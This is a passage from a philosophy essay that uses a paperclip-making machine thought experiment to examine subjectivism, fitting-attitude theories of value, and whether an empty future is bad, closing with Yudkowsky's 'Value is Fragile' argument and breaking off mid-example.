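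### When someone else cares about other things

Imagine that Ruth could meet one of the paperclip makers. It cares about paperclips as she cares about music, with similar hopes and disappointments, and no amount of clear thinking would change that. It wants to melt down the strings of the last piano. If subjectivists are right, it has a reason to do so, this reason has the same standing as Ruth's reason to stop it, and neither of them is making a mistake.

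Two reasons have equal standing if both depend on what somebody cares about and no further standard ranks one above the other. Equal standing in this sense doesn't imply that Ruth should care less about the piano or give the paperclips equal weight. To show that she ought to give up her concern because it is *only* hers, someone would need a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's concerns, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

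The paperclip maker's wishes can still count for Ruth if she cares about it or about treating it fairly, as she very likely would. Pál-Wallin thinks Williams overlooked another way they could count. When people meet someone face to face, they can feel gripped by that person's situation without any deliberation, and he argues that the person's reason then applies to them too. If Ruth saw the paperclip maker in despair because it had run out of wire, she might find herself looking for some. On his account, a written description of its distant descendants wouldn't have this effect, because the effect requires a direct encounter.

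Williams made a related argument that if nothing has absolute importance, human activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. Someone who tells Ruth that music doesn't matter in the scheme of the universe hasn't shown that it is unimportant, since there is no cosmic ranking in which it comes near the bottom. Williams thought that people who felt gloomy about this, such as Bertrand Russell, were confused.

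Some of them may be. But a person can understand that there is no such ranking and still wish there were, as an atheist may regret that there is no God to bless her. She would contradict herself if she thought it objectively bad that nothing is objectively bad, but she can be sad without thinking that, simply because she doesn't have something she wanted very much. Ruth might feel this way on learning that the paperclip maker, which is about to destroy the last piano, isn't overlooking anything.

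Ruth would have more cause for dismay if the paperclip maker were cruel. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has nothing in his S that would lead him to treat her better. Williams was willing to call him brutal and selfish, but not to say that he has a reason to be nicer to her. Many people regard this as a strong objection to subjectivism, and it is an uncomfortable result. But his wife still has good reason to leave, and neighbours who care about her have reasons to help her do so. If subjectivists are right, Ruth can likewise try to save the piano, but she can't truthfully tell the paperclip maker that it has a reason to help her unless saving the piano would serve something it already cares about.

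## Whether sadness would be fitting, and for whom

Ruth could make the stronger claim that the end of human music merits sadness, not just that she cares about the music and the paperclip maker doesn't. If it does merit sadness, the paperclip maker is overlooking something.

### Sublime or pretty

C. S. Lewis began *The Abolition of Man* (1943) with a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge at a waterfall. One tourist called it "sublime" and another called it "pretty". Coleridge silently agreed with the first and rejected the second with disgust. Lewis found the story in a school textbook, which taught pupils that the tourist who said "sublime" only appeared to be talking about the waterfall and really meant "I have sublime feelings".

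Lewis replied that this fails even as a translation. People who find a waterfall sublime feel something like reverence, which is humble rather than sublime. By the same method, "You are contemptible" would mean "I have contemptible feelings". Lewis thought Coleridge took sides because he believed that a waterfall can deserve one response more than another, whatever the people looking at it feel. Lewis admitted that he didn't enjoy the company of small children, and considered this a defect in himself, like being tone-deaf.

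If the textbook were right, Ruth would only be reporting her feelings when she said "that future would be sad," and others could disagree with her only by doubting her word. The two tourists wouldn't have disagreed either, since each could have been right about their own feelings. Philosophers who connect fit with badness, whichever they think explains the other, reject this account. They allow that Ruth can be sad about a future that doesn't merit sadness, and that someone who feels nothing about the empty future may not be feeling the sadness it merits.

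### Which comes first

Applied to bad outcomes, fitting-attitude theory is the following claim:

> An outcome is bad if and only if, and because, it is fitting to have a negative attitude to it.

Many opponents of the theory accept the "if and only if", which means that the bad outcomes are exactly the ones that merit negative attitudes, but they reject the "because". Suppose a fire destroys a library that held the only copies of some letters. On the theory, the fire is bad because the loss of the letters makes dismay fitting. On the reverse view, dismay is fitting because the loss of the letters makes the fire bad.

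The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano held an early version of the theory, claiming in 1889 that for something to have value is for it to be correct to love it. According to Howard and Rowland's *Fittingness*, he explained that people love or hate correctly when their feelings are "adequate to their object", meaning appropriate or fitting. In the 1930s and 1940s A. C. Ewing defined the good as the fitting object of a "pro attitude", a broad term for responses such as desire, approval and admiration. He also thought fit could explain the rest of ethics, including what people ought to do.

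T. M. Scanlon revived fitting-attitude theory in 1998, using reasons in place of fit. On his account, something is valuable when it has *other* properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. He called this "passing the buck" from value to those other properties. On this view, the fact that nothing in the empty future has any experience gives Ruth a reason to be averse to it, and she would be counting that fact twice if she listed the future's badness as a second reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can accept the theory without accepting this part of Scanlon's view.

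One advantage of the theory is its simplicity. Shameful acts merit shame, admirable people merit admiration, and so on. Someone who thinks the value always comes first has to treat shamefulness, admirability and the rest as separate basic facts, whereas fitting-attitude theorists need only one basic relation and a variety of feelings. They can also explain why bad outcomes call for a response from us, because on their view calling for that response is what makes an outcome bad.

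But many people would say that dismay is fitting because the fire was terrible, not the other way round. Orsi and Garcia (2021) turn this thought into an argument in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*. Whether an attitude fits depends partly on what the attitude is like. We have to mention what admiration and anger are like to explain why an artistic achievement merits admiration and not anger. But it seems we can explain why the achievement is *good* just by mentioning its originality and beauty. If fit and value have different explanations, they aren't the same property.

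This seems right about the empty future. The lack of any experience seems enough to explain why that future is bad, although explaining why it merits sadness and not amusement requires saying something about sadness. The argument against fitting-attitude theory is weaker for values that obviously involve a feeling, since anything shameful must have something to do with shame. Someone could therefore accept the theory about what is shameful or pitiful and still agree with G. E. Moore that plain goodness has no further explanation.

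Ruth can make her argument without settling which comes first. Either way, she has to point to facts about the future that make sadness fitting, because repeating that it is fitting only restates her conclusion.

### A demon who demands sadness

In 2000, Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will kill someone unless he values a cup of mud. Suppose the demon instead tells Ruth that he will torture everyone in her street unless she is sad that a neighbour's child has recovered from pneumonia. She seems to have an excellent reason to be sad, but the recovery is good, so an outcome can't be bad simply because there is a reason to be sad about it. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason, and anyone who explains value in terms of reasons has to exclude it.

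Derek Parfit, John Skorupski and Jonathan Way deny that the threat is a reason for Ruth to be sad. They think it is only a reason for her to *want* to be sad, or to try to make herself sad. In their favour, she can't become sad about the child's recovery on the ground that a demon has threatened the street. She would have to use some trick, such as listening to a requiem until it made her sad. Still, with the whole street in danger, it sounds odd to say that nothing favours her being sad. *Reasons Wrong and Right* observes that the label "wrong kind" can mislead, because such reasons may be very strong.

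These sceptics often add that a fact is a reason for a response only if a person could respond *for* that reason. Mark Schroeder's example of Nate is an apparent counterexample. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, and a surprise party is waiting for him next door. The party seems to be a reason for him to want to go next door, but he can't want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. So a fitting-attitude theorist who uses such reasons to explain the value of his going can't also require that people be able to respond to them.

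Another answer is that the threat is about the attitude and not its object, since it makes being sad useful but has no bearing on the child's recovery. But the demon could instead threaten the street unless Ruth is sad about *him*. His threat would then be a fact about the object of her sadness, yet it wouldn't make sadness about him fitting. Some good reasons are also about the attitude. If Ruth will learn more tomorrow, that is a good reason not to form an intention today, though it concerns the timing of the intention and not the merits of what she might do.

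Schroeder proposed instead that reasons of the right kind are those that everyone engaged in an activity shares because they are engaged in it. A bribe to believe something is the wrong kind of reason because only the person who will receive it has that reason, whereas a proof gives everyone who forms beliefs a reason to believe its conclusion. *Getting Attitudes Right*, by Nathan Howard, describes a counterexample from Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, in which a god exists necessarily and rewards everyone who believes in it. Everyone who forms beliefs would share that incentive, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the god exists.

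McHugh and Way answer that fit is basic. The threat can be a reason for Ruth to be sad, and perhaps she ought to be sad, but the child's recovery doesn't merit sadness and so isn't bad. Ó Maonaile (2025), in *Fittingness and Other Normative Categories*, also argues that neither value nor the balance of reasons can explain fit. Treating fit as basic gives the right verdict about every demon so far, but it seems to name the difference without explaining it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen complained in 2004 that they had no independent grasp of fit. Schroeder thinks that a full account of fit will have to use reasons.

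People can recognise the difference without a theory of it, though, and they need to, because milder cases than the demon's are common. A campaigner might tell Ruth that politicians will act against the empty future only if enough voters are sad about it. If that is true, perhaps she should reread the description regularly to make herself sad, but the campaigner has given her no reason to think that the future is bad.

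### Wrong to feel, but fitting

A related mistake is to infer that a feeling isn't fitting because it would be wrong to have it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called this the "moralistic fallacy". They thought a cruel joke can still be funny. If it is, amusement fits it, even if a decent person would try not to laugh.

Suppose Ruth broods about the empty future all through her granddaughter's wedding, and her son tells her that it is selfish to mope about it that day. He may well be right, but he has given her no reason to think that the empty future doesn't merit sadness. If someone calls her sadness about the populated future bigoted, they might mean that she thinks less of its inhabitants than they deserve, in which case they are questioning whether her sadness is fitting. Or they might only mean that it is ugly to feel such sadness, which is a criticism of Ruth and has no bearing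 on how good or bad that future would be.

A feeling can also be fitting by luck. If a man grieves because a notorious liar told him that his cousin had died, and the cousin really has died, his grief is fitting even though he had no good grounds for it. A feeling can also be the right kind but the wrong strength. A little sadness may be fitting after missing a train, but a week of sadness would be too much.

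### Aversion instead of sadness

Fitting-attitude theory, as stated above, leaves the "negative attitude" unspecified. Ruth has been talking about sadness, but sadness seems both too narrow and too broad. An unjust verdict may merit anger more than sadness. It is bad for a creature to be in pain its whole life, but the creature hasn't obviously lost anything. When a daughter leaves home for the job she has always wanted, her parents' sadness about the empty bedroom seems fitting, although the move is good for everybody. So fitting sadness shows at most that an outcome is bad in some respect.

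Graham Oddie argues that the attitudes that matter for plain goodness and badness are desire and aversion. On his account, the good is what it is fitting to desire, the bad is what it is fitting to be averse to, and the better is what it is fitting to prefer. These attitudes suit outcomes that may never happen. Nobody can be sad *that* the galaxy is empty unless it is empty, but Ruth can be averse to its becoming so, and she can prefer one possible future to another while both are still possible. (This also matters for worlds that contain nobody to respond to them.)

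Oddie thinks that to desire something is for it to *appear* good to you, whatever you believe, much as a stick in water appears bent. Aversion would then be an appearance of badness. *No good fit* (Bykvist 2009) takes up the old complaint that this makes it circular to explain the bad as what it is fitting to be averse to. The theory would amount to "the bad is what fittingly appears bad", which may be true but can't explain what badness is. A theory that uses sadness instead has the same problem if sadness presents its object as a loss.

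The circularity is most direct if a fitting emotion is just an accurate one, in the way that a true belief is accurate. Naar argues in *The Fittingness of Emotions* that fittingness isn't accuracy. When we call someone worthy of admiration, we mean that what she has done counts in favour of admiring her. But the mere truth of a claim doesn't count in favour of believing it; evidence does. This seems a fair account of how people talk about merit, but it doesn't save fitting-attitude theory from circularity, and Naar doesn't intend it to. He assumes for the sake of argument that value comes first and that a thing's value makes an emotion about it fitting.

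### When grief fades

Another disadvantage of sadness as a measure of badness is that it wears off. A woman whose husband dies may grieve intensely for some months and then recover most of her spirits, although he is still dead. Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, asks whether her reduced grief can still be fitting. He sets aside cases in which the event itself has stopped mattering. For example, he was devastated in sixth grade when a boy left him out of a birthday party, but he isn't now because he no longer cares about what he missed. The widow's case is different because she still cares about her husband.

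Moller concludes that her grief often does stop fitting. He explains the change by what emotions do for people. If a child became furious with her parents at ten and stayed just as furious for ever, her anger could never alert her to anything they did later. Emotions have to reset, like an alarm, whether or not what set them off has gone away. He compares this to people's insensitivity to the size of a loss. He thinks people are partly blind to their losses but needn't try to grieve for ever, because they have practical reasons not to and little choice anyway.

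Others argue that grief can fade and still be fitting. Some hold that the object of grief changes over time, or that fittingness applies to the whole course of an emotion rather than to each moment. Fritz (2025) argues in *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change* that even if a loss hasn't changed, it can merit either diminished grief or grief that returns strongly. On this view, the widow would not be mistaken to feel cheerful in March and desolate in April.

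This is awkward for anyone who explains how bad an outcome is by how much sadness it merits. Suppose the husband's death merits intense grief in the first month and only mild grief ten years later. His death would then seem to have become less bad. A fitting-attitude theorist could agree with Moller that intense grief still fits, but would then have to say that nearly every widow ends up grieving too little. If Fritz is right, no single amount of grief is the fitting amount, so the grief that fits can't determine how bad the death was.

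Preference doesn't fade the way sadness does. Ten years later the widow may go weeks without grieving but still prefer, just as firmly, that her husband had lived. That counts in favour of Oddie's choice of attitudes. Moller also suggests that sadness and happiness respond more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how they stand. If so, sadness might well suit the moment when the last mind disappears but be a poor guide to the billion years afterwards. When Ruth's sadness about the empty future fades, as it very likely will, she can ask whether she would still prefer a future with somebody in it.

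### Relief at a grandmother's death

Barry Maguire's claim that there are no reasons for emotions threatens Scanlon's version of the theory in particular. If Maguire is right, the bad can't be what people have reason to be sad about. He argues from the death of his own grandmother, an example Faraci recounts in *We Have No Reason to Think There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes*. She had been suffering badly and believed that she would rejoin her husband, so relief seemed fitting. She was also the head of the family and had a wonderful sense of humour, so sadness seemed fitting too. The two didn't cancel out and leave him with a duty to feel nothing. So these facts about her don't compete the way reasons for action do, and Maguire thinks they also lack weights.

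Faraci replies that reasons for action don't always compete either. If one button will save five people and another will save a sixth, the reasons to push them compete only if there is no time to push both. People usually can't do two things at once, but they can feel sad in one respect and relieved in another. He thinks this is a difference between acting and feeling, not between two kinds of support.

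He also describes a dragon with sharp claws and a murderous look who says that she only wants to be friends. Her claws or her look alone might not be enough to make fear fitting despite what she says, but the two together might be. If so, the facts that bear on whether fear is fitting add up and weigh against each other after all. A feeling either fits or doesn't, but that doesn't rule out such weighing, since the reasons for and against an action have weights even though the action is either permissible or not.

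The dragon example is the best of these replies, although Maguire could say that the claws and the look are only evidence of one thing, the danger. Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, takes a position in between, agreeing with Maguire that facts supporting one emotion don't cancel facts supporting another, but concluding that emotions have their own special kind of reason. *How there Could be Reasons for Affective Attitudes* (2020) also defends the view that all such support comes from reasons, but its defence depends on other unfinished work, including a good way to tell the right kinds of reason from the wrong ones.

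Brentano's version of the theory can survive even if Maguire is right, since Maguire accepts that emotions can be fitting. But Maguire's grandmother case still matters to Ruth. If relief and sadness about a death can both be fitting, then someone can agree with Ruth that sadness about the populated future is fitting, but think gladness is fitting too, because its inhabitants live well. To compare that future as a whole with another, she and that person would have to turn to preference.

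### Sarah and two strangers

In the comparative version of the theory, one outcome is better than another if and only if, and because, it is fitting to prefer it. This leaves open for whom the preference must be fitting. Most philosophers think betterness is agent-neutral, so the same outcome can't be better for Ruth to bring about and worse for her neighbour to bring about. The natural answer is therefore that it must be fitting for everyone to prefer the better outcome.

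Ewing had already noticed the difficulty with this in 1939. In Nathan Howard's version of the problem, Sam's friend Sarah and a stranger called Steven are both in trouble, and Sam prefers that Sarah should be the one to escape. She is witty and Steven has no charisma, but that doesn't make her escape better than his. Sam's preference seems fitting all the same. The following claims are then hard to hold together:

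1. Two outcomes are equally good if and only if it is fitting for everyone to be indifferent between them.
2. Sarah's escape and Steven's escape would be equally good.
3. It is fitting for Sam to prefer Sarah's escape, and not to be indifferent.

The problem gets worse if two strangers could escape in Sarah's place. Their escape would presumably be better than hers, but it may still be fitting for Sam to prefer hers. If so, an outcome can be better even though it isn't fitting for everyone to prefer it.

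In *Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge* (2009), Jonas Olson argues that every version of the theory faces this problem, whether it uses fit, reasons or requirements. He responds by rejecting the third claim. He thinks friendship, like the demon's threat, gives Sam a reason to prefer Sarah's escape without making the preference fitting. If he is right, a theory that treats fit as basic can deal with the demon and the friend in the same way.

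Critics find the comparison strained, because someone who denies that the threat is a reason to be sad will find it much harder to deny that friendship is a reason for Sam's preference. Sarah's friendship also seems to merit his preference, whereas the child's recovery does nothing to merit Ruth's sadness. Olson could answer with D'Arms and Jacobson's warning that even if indifference would be disloyal of Sam, it doesn't follow that it wouldn't fit. This is a good reply about preference but less convincing about grief. If Sarah dies, Sam will grieve for her more than he would have for Steven, and his grief seems to fit what he has lost rather than being only a way of being loyal.

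Theorists who use reasons can more simply say that an outcome is better when the *agent-neutral* reasons favour preferring it. Sam's friendship is a reason only for him, so they can set it aside. McHugh and Way similarly say that the better outcome is the one it is fitting for a *neutral* agent to prefer. An agent is neutral about two outcomes if any preference between them that is fitting for that agent is fitting for everyone. Sam isn't neutral about Sarah and Steven, so his preference doesn't count.

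Nathan Howard objects with a case he calls Popular Sarah. Suppose that Sam, Sarah and Steven are the only people who exist, and that all three, including Sarah herself, are Sarah's friends. It is then fitting for everyone to prefer her escape to Steven's. By McHugh and Way's definition, Sam is now neutral and Sarah's escape is now better. But nothing about Sam's preference has changed, and it is still biased even though everyone shares it. McHugh and Way could require that the preference be fitting for every *possible* agent, which would again rule out preferences based on Sam's friendship. Howard thinks impartiality depends on which features of a situation someone responds to, not on how many other people would respond the same way.

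Michael Smith rejects the assumption that betterness is neutral and holds that outcomes are better or worse only relative to someone. Sarah's escape is better relative to Sam, Steven's is better relative to Steven's mother, and the two may be equally good relative to a passer-by. Smith therefore doesn't have to say that Sam's preference is unfitting, or to find a neutral agent. Schroeder has questioned whether "better relative to Sam" means anything, but Smith can explain it as what it is fitting for Sam to prefer.

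This removes the contradiction, but most philosophers think its implications are too hard to accept. If Sam argues with Steven's mother about which escape would be better, Smith has to say that both may be right and that there is no further fact about betterness for them to dispute. When a passer-by tells Sam that it would be better if the two strangers escaped, she seems to mean more than that it would be better relative to her. She may find Sam's preference quite understandable and still think that he can see her point.

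### Ruth at a public meeting

Suppose that Ruth tells a public meeting, "It is fitting for me to be sad about the populated future." Everybody there could agree with her and still support that future, just as neighbours at a funeral can think the widow's grief fitting without sharing it. The others may owe Ruth some tact, and her sadness may give her friends a reason to sit with her afterwards. But her sadness doesn't commit anyone to thinking that future worse than the alternatives, any more than Sam's preference commits Steven's mother to thinking that Sarah's escape would be better.

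Sadness about an outcome can be fitting for one person and not for another, which is easy to overlook because the word "sad" doesn't show whom it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the awesome, which calls for awe from anyone, with the shameful, which calls for shame only from the person who did the deed and perhaps from those close to them. Some outcomes, like a child's death, seem to be sad for anyone. Others are more like shameful acts, as when a family sells the house that a man grew up in and his sadness can be fitting although the buyer has nothing to be sad about. If fit also depends on what a person cares about, as Pál-Wallin thinks, a great many cases will be like the house.

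Ruth can address everyone if she claims that her grounds for sadness would make it fitting for anybody. She can test this by restating those grounds without "I", "my" or "our". "Nothing in the empty future has any experience" needs no change, and a stranger can consider it as well as she can. "Nobody will remember my town" becomes "nobody will remember a certain town of four thousand people", which does much less to show why anyone else should be sad. She may be able to add something that strangers could appreciate, such as the town's way of settling quarrels, which nobody has tried elsewhere. If she can't, her sadness may still be fitting, but she should offer it to the meeting as information about herself.

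Suppose she says that the populated future is sad because human beings will be gone, and everyone in the hall is sad with her. They may all be right to be sad, but their agreement wouldn't settle whether she had passed the test. The audience can't include the paperclip makers, and everyone in it, like Sarah's three friends, is connected to those they hope will survive.

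## Judging a future in which nobody is left to be sad

An empty future contains nobody who could be sad about it. This seems to be a problem for fitting-attitude theory, which holds that an outcome is bad because negative attitudes to it are fitting. If a world contains nobody who could have an attitude, it is unclear whose attitude would be fitting, and so how that world could be good or bad. Philosophers who think an outcome's badness explains why negative attitudes to it are fitting don't face this puzzle, and one of them devised the best-known example of worlds with nobody in them.

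### A beautiful world that nobody sees

In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. Nobody ever lives in either world, so nobody enjoys the first or is disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it.

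Readers can compare the two worlds only by picturing them, and someone who pictures a sunset is already enjoying it a little. They may therefore prefer the beautiful world because they enjoy imagining it, even though nobody in the example sees it. In the last chapter of the same book, Moore himself called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being aware of beauty, and in *Ethics* (1912) he suggested that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

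If unseen beauty counts, the empty future would be somewhat better if the machines were beautiful, and better still if they left the planets alone. If only experience counts, every world without experience has zero value. A hedonist will then say that the empty future is neither good nor bad in itself, but is worse than a future of happy lives and better than a future of miserable ones. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, imagines people being born forever into miserable lives with no chance of improvement, and thinks that extinction would clearly be better. So when Ruth calls the empty future bad, she needs to say what she is comparing it with.

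### Happy egrets

In 2009 Krister Bykvist used the puzzle to argue against fitting-attitude theory. He imagined a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future agents (beings that can act intentionally). The egrets' happiness seems good, so the theory implies that it is fitting to favour this world. But Bykvist argued that several common ways of favouring something can't be fitting here. Nobody can intentionally bring about a world without agents, since whoever did so would be an agent in it. He then varied the example so that the world contains no believers. Nobody can rationally take pleasure in believing that there are happy egrets and no believers, because having the belief makes it false.

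One reply is that people alive now can judge it. This works for the empty future, which comes after Ruth in the same history. She can believe without contradiction that in ten thousand years nobody will believe anything, be averse to that, and try to prevent it. But the reply doesn't help with the egrets, who never share a history with anybody. It would also be strange if the empty future were bad only because Ruth had once lived. If humans had never evolved and the same machines had somehow filled the same galaxy, that galaxy would seem no better.

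Orsi, in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, defends the theory by arguing that judges needn't belong to the world they judge. People who read about the egrets can contemplate them with pleasure, much as they respond to daydreams and novels about things they know don't exist, and this pleasure seems fitting. Jonathan Dancy had raised a similar case in 2000, about a person without friends or relatives who dies suddenly, far from any help. Even if nobody in that world is in a position to grieve, someone in ours who reads about the death can fittingly be sorry.

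To explain how good or bad a world is, the theory also has to specify how strong these feelings should be, which is harder. It may be fitting to be more upset by a recent tragedy with a few victims than by the Punic Wars, and more upset by 100 deaths that happened yesterday than by 101 that merely could have happened. Orsi suggests asking how it would be fitting to feel behind a "veil of ignorance", where people ignore who they are, when they live and which world is actual. Bykvist had objected that people contemplating a world without contemplators can't ignore which world is actual, since they know that they aren't in the one they are contemplating. Orsi answers that they can know this and still treat it as irrelevant. Ruth could treat the ten thousand years between her and the empty future in the same way. But the theory then needs a rule for which facts to set aside. The obvious rule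 is to set aside those that make no difference to how good the world is, but that rule relies on the very judgments of goodness that the theory is supposed to explain.

The theory has a further difficulty with bad things in our own world that nobody ever thinks of. Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, asks us to suppose that some truth is important but that nobody in the actual world ever has any attitude towards it. It seems bad that everybody misses it, but nobody in our world can be sorry that this particular truth goes unnoticed, because then somebody would have thought of it. Someone in another possible world might be sorry, but that person has no causal connection with our world, so it is hard to explain how their sorrow could be about our world and not another just like it. Much of the empty future would raise the same problem. Ruth can be averse to its emptiness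 in general, but nobody will ever think about one particular planet whose crystal caves the machines melt down for titanium. If Moore's first opinion was right and losing the caves is bad, a defender of the theory still has to explain whose attitude makes it bad.

### Good only if nobody favours it

Andrew Reisner constructed a harder case, in which favouring something makes it bad. In the version in *against the first views* (Reisner 2023), a powerful being relieves suffering around the world whenever she waves her left arm, provided that nobody ever favours her doing so. If anyone ever does, the same wave causes suffering. The wave is good as long as nobody favours it, but Reisner argues that nobody has a reason to favour it, because favouring it would make it bad. If he is right, something can be good without anyone having a reason to favour it.

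Defenders of the theory can again appeal to people in other possible worlds, who could favour the wave without triggering the harm. Reisner finds this odd because the theory requires a reason that somebody actually has, and he thinks this appeal describes only one that somebody might have had.

Rowland has suggested that the theory could instead say how it *would* be fitting to respond if anyone were around who could value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this deals with the egrets, because anyone who turned up could fittingly be glad of the egrets' happiness. It doesn't obviously deal with the arm, because that world already contains people who can value things, and the wave would do harm if they favoured it. Reisner assumes that an attitude can be fitting only if its object would still merit it once somebody had the attitude, and Rowland argues that this assumption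 is false.

Rowland's version also needs care when we apply it to the empty future, because a future containing someone averse to it would not be empty. Orsi makes a similar point about the lonely death, which would be a different and less lonely death if somebody in the dead person's world knew about it and grieved. Ruth can avoid the problem by asking how a visitor should feel about the galaxy as it would have been without the visitor. But then the visitor is judging a world from outside it, as Ruth already does.

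None of these cases gives Ruth a reason to think that the empty future isn't bad. Bykvist and Reisner find it plausible that the egrets' happiness and the wave are good, and use that to test the theory. If the theory fails, we should revise it or give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a theorist could apply the theory to some values and not others. Perhaps something can be valuable in a world with nobody to value it, though it is doubtful that anything could be shameful in a world without shame.

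### The last children

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler described a less remote case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), borrowing it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everybody has become infertile, but everyone already alive can expect a normal lifespan. Scheffler still expected widespread grief and apathy. He thought people would lose heart even in many activities with no obvious connection to future generations, and concluded that the existence of strangers after our deaths matters to us far more than we usually notice.

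In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard says that imagining this scenario fills her with more panic and dread than imagining her own death or even the eventual death of everyone she knows. Her co-host, the economist Robin Hanson, also finds it horrifying but doubts that people would lie on the couch all day or turn violent. He says that people cooperate more in real disasters than in disaster films, and that the last generation might take their lives more seriously. Callard replies that a flood or an invading army gives people something to do together, whereas here they would only have learned a terrible fact. Neither has any data, and people may well exaggerate when they predict their own feelings.

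If Scheffler is right about how people would react, their grief would show that they care about more than their own lives and the lives of people they know. Part of the grief might have a more ordinary explanation, since the last people to grow old would have nobody younger to nurse them. But we can imagine reliable robots doing that. If people were still desolate, it would plausibly be about the end of humanity itself.

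People would despair if they learned that humanity was going to end, but their despair wouldn't show that a world without humans is bad. A convincing false report would cause the same despair, so the despair is a harm caused by believing that humanity will end. To find out whether people object to anything else, we can offer them a harmless pill that prevents the despair. Most of them would presumably still want there to be children. They could then say what they wanted children to inherit or carry on, and other people could consider whether those things were worth continuing.

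Callard also worries that humanity might be a "pyramid scheme". If each generation's lives have meaning only because another generation comes after it, then the last generation's lives have none. The generation before it works for people whose lives have no meaning, so its own lives have none either, and so on back to the present. Humanity won't last forever, so this would be a problem even if the end were a billion years off.

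Hanson compares this to a game that two players repeat many times. If they know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, cooperation can last. Callard isn't reassured, because a generation that doesn't know it is the last would only be deceiving itself. Her way out is to distinguish thinking that human life is wonderful and there should be more of it from thinking that it has value only if something comes later. Ruth should take the first view. If she argues that an eventually empty galaxy would make life today pointless, she is committed to thinking that it's pointless anyway, unless some galaxy can stay inhabited for ever.

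### Whether it matters that humanity lasts

Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture. According to Fanciullo, Frick thinks that people who respond properly to this value will be disposed to make sure that humanity survives and flourishes. On this view, the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the loss of future happiness. Scheffler later defended a similar view, that people have reasons to keep the chain of generations going whether or not they are attached to it.

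Fanciullo objects that this extra value would sometimes make up for bad lives. Suppose a life barely worth living counts as +1, a life barely not worth living counts as −1, and humanity's survival counts as +1,000. A future with 10,000 lives of the first sort and 10,500 of the second totals 10,000 − 10,500 + 1,000 = 500, which would make it better than extinction even though most people in it have lives that aren't worth living. Frick could say that survival counts only if the lives are good on balance. But then a change in a single life could add about 1,000 to the total, and Fanciullo thinks any such restriction would be arbitrary.

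The objection is less damaging than it looks. Someone who thinks a culture is valuable for its own sake may accept that people should endure some hardship to preserve it, and could say the same of humanity. The objection also doesn't affect Ruth's comparison between the empty future and one in which people live well, because the happiness and the extra value both favour the future with people in it.

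James Lenman raised a different doubt in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). Humanity will die out at some point, so the practical question is whether it matters if this happens later rather than sooner. Lenman argued that it is hard to say why the timing should matter from a timeless and impersonal point of view, particularly if the number of human beings doesn't matter. He added that we can't say an early end would spoil humanity's story, because human history has no natural narrative shape. He accepted that people have good reasons to want humanity to continue for now, such as concern for their children and for projects they have begun, but these reasons make sense only from the point of view of a particular generation.

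A utilitarian will reject the assumption about numbers, since a longer history can contain more happy lives. Hanson compares two civilisations that each contain 10 billion lives. One has a billion people in each of ten generations, and the other has a million in each of ten thousand generations. He says that people clearly prefer the longer one, though he can't remember whether he ever ran a survey on this. If they are right to prefer it, how long a civilisation lasts matters apart from how many people live in it. Callard suspects that they imagine themselves living in each civilisation and just like being far from the end. In that case, their preference is about their own comfort and is not an objection to Lenman.

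If Lenman is right, Ruth can still have strong reasons to oppose the empty future, but they will be agent-relative, applying only to people who share her place in history. If Frick is right, even a stranger who had never met a human being would have some reason to want humanity to survive. Neither view depends on anyone being sad. But human extinction isn't quite the same as the empty future, since animals or other successors could have experiences after humans had gone.

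### How much a small mistake could destroy

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that nearly every future outside the control of human values would be worthless, whether or not anything in it had experiences. According to *Value is Fragile*, his essay on the website Read the Sequences, any future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He isn't asking for familiar company. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't imagine and lives he couldn't understand, but thinks that we would get one only if things went right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

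1. A worthwhile future needs several things at once, and losing just one of them can leave almost nothing worth having.
2. A mind can be extremely capable without caring about all of these things, which humans care about because of how they happened to evolve.
3. If the minds that shape the future don't care about one of them, nothing else will provide it.
4. So if their goals don't inherit human values in detail, the future will very probably lack something it needs.
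5. So that future will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A mind with almost all of our values except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky considers wanting novelty for its own sake a human peculiarity. Some people expect any intelligent mind to get bored because trying new things is useful, but he argues that it is useful only up to a point. A mind pursuing some other goal would explore as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option it had found.

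Another example, closer to the empty future, is a mind with all our values except that it places no value on experience. It might make real discoveries for billions of years with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist.

Yudkowsky also describes a future that goes wrong as one "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". Ruth is sad at the thought of getting the empty future, but this more unusual test is whether she would be sad to lose it. If she heard that somebody had called off the titanium cubes, she would probably not feel sorry for anyone. That would be a sign, though not proof, that nothing in that future is worth having.

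The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's objection that each of Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values removes something important altogether. Such examples don't show that a mind with a small error somewhere in its values would do as much damage, although Yudkowsky has sometimes suggested that it would.

A toy example shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose a machine can divide 100 units of effort between pleasure and variety, and the real worth of the result is the amount of pleasure multiplied by the amount of variety.

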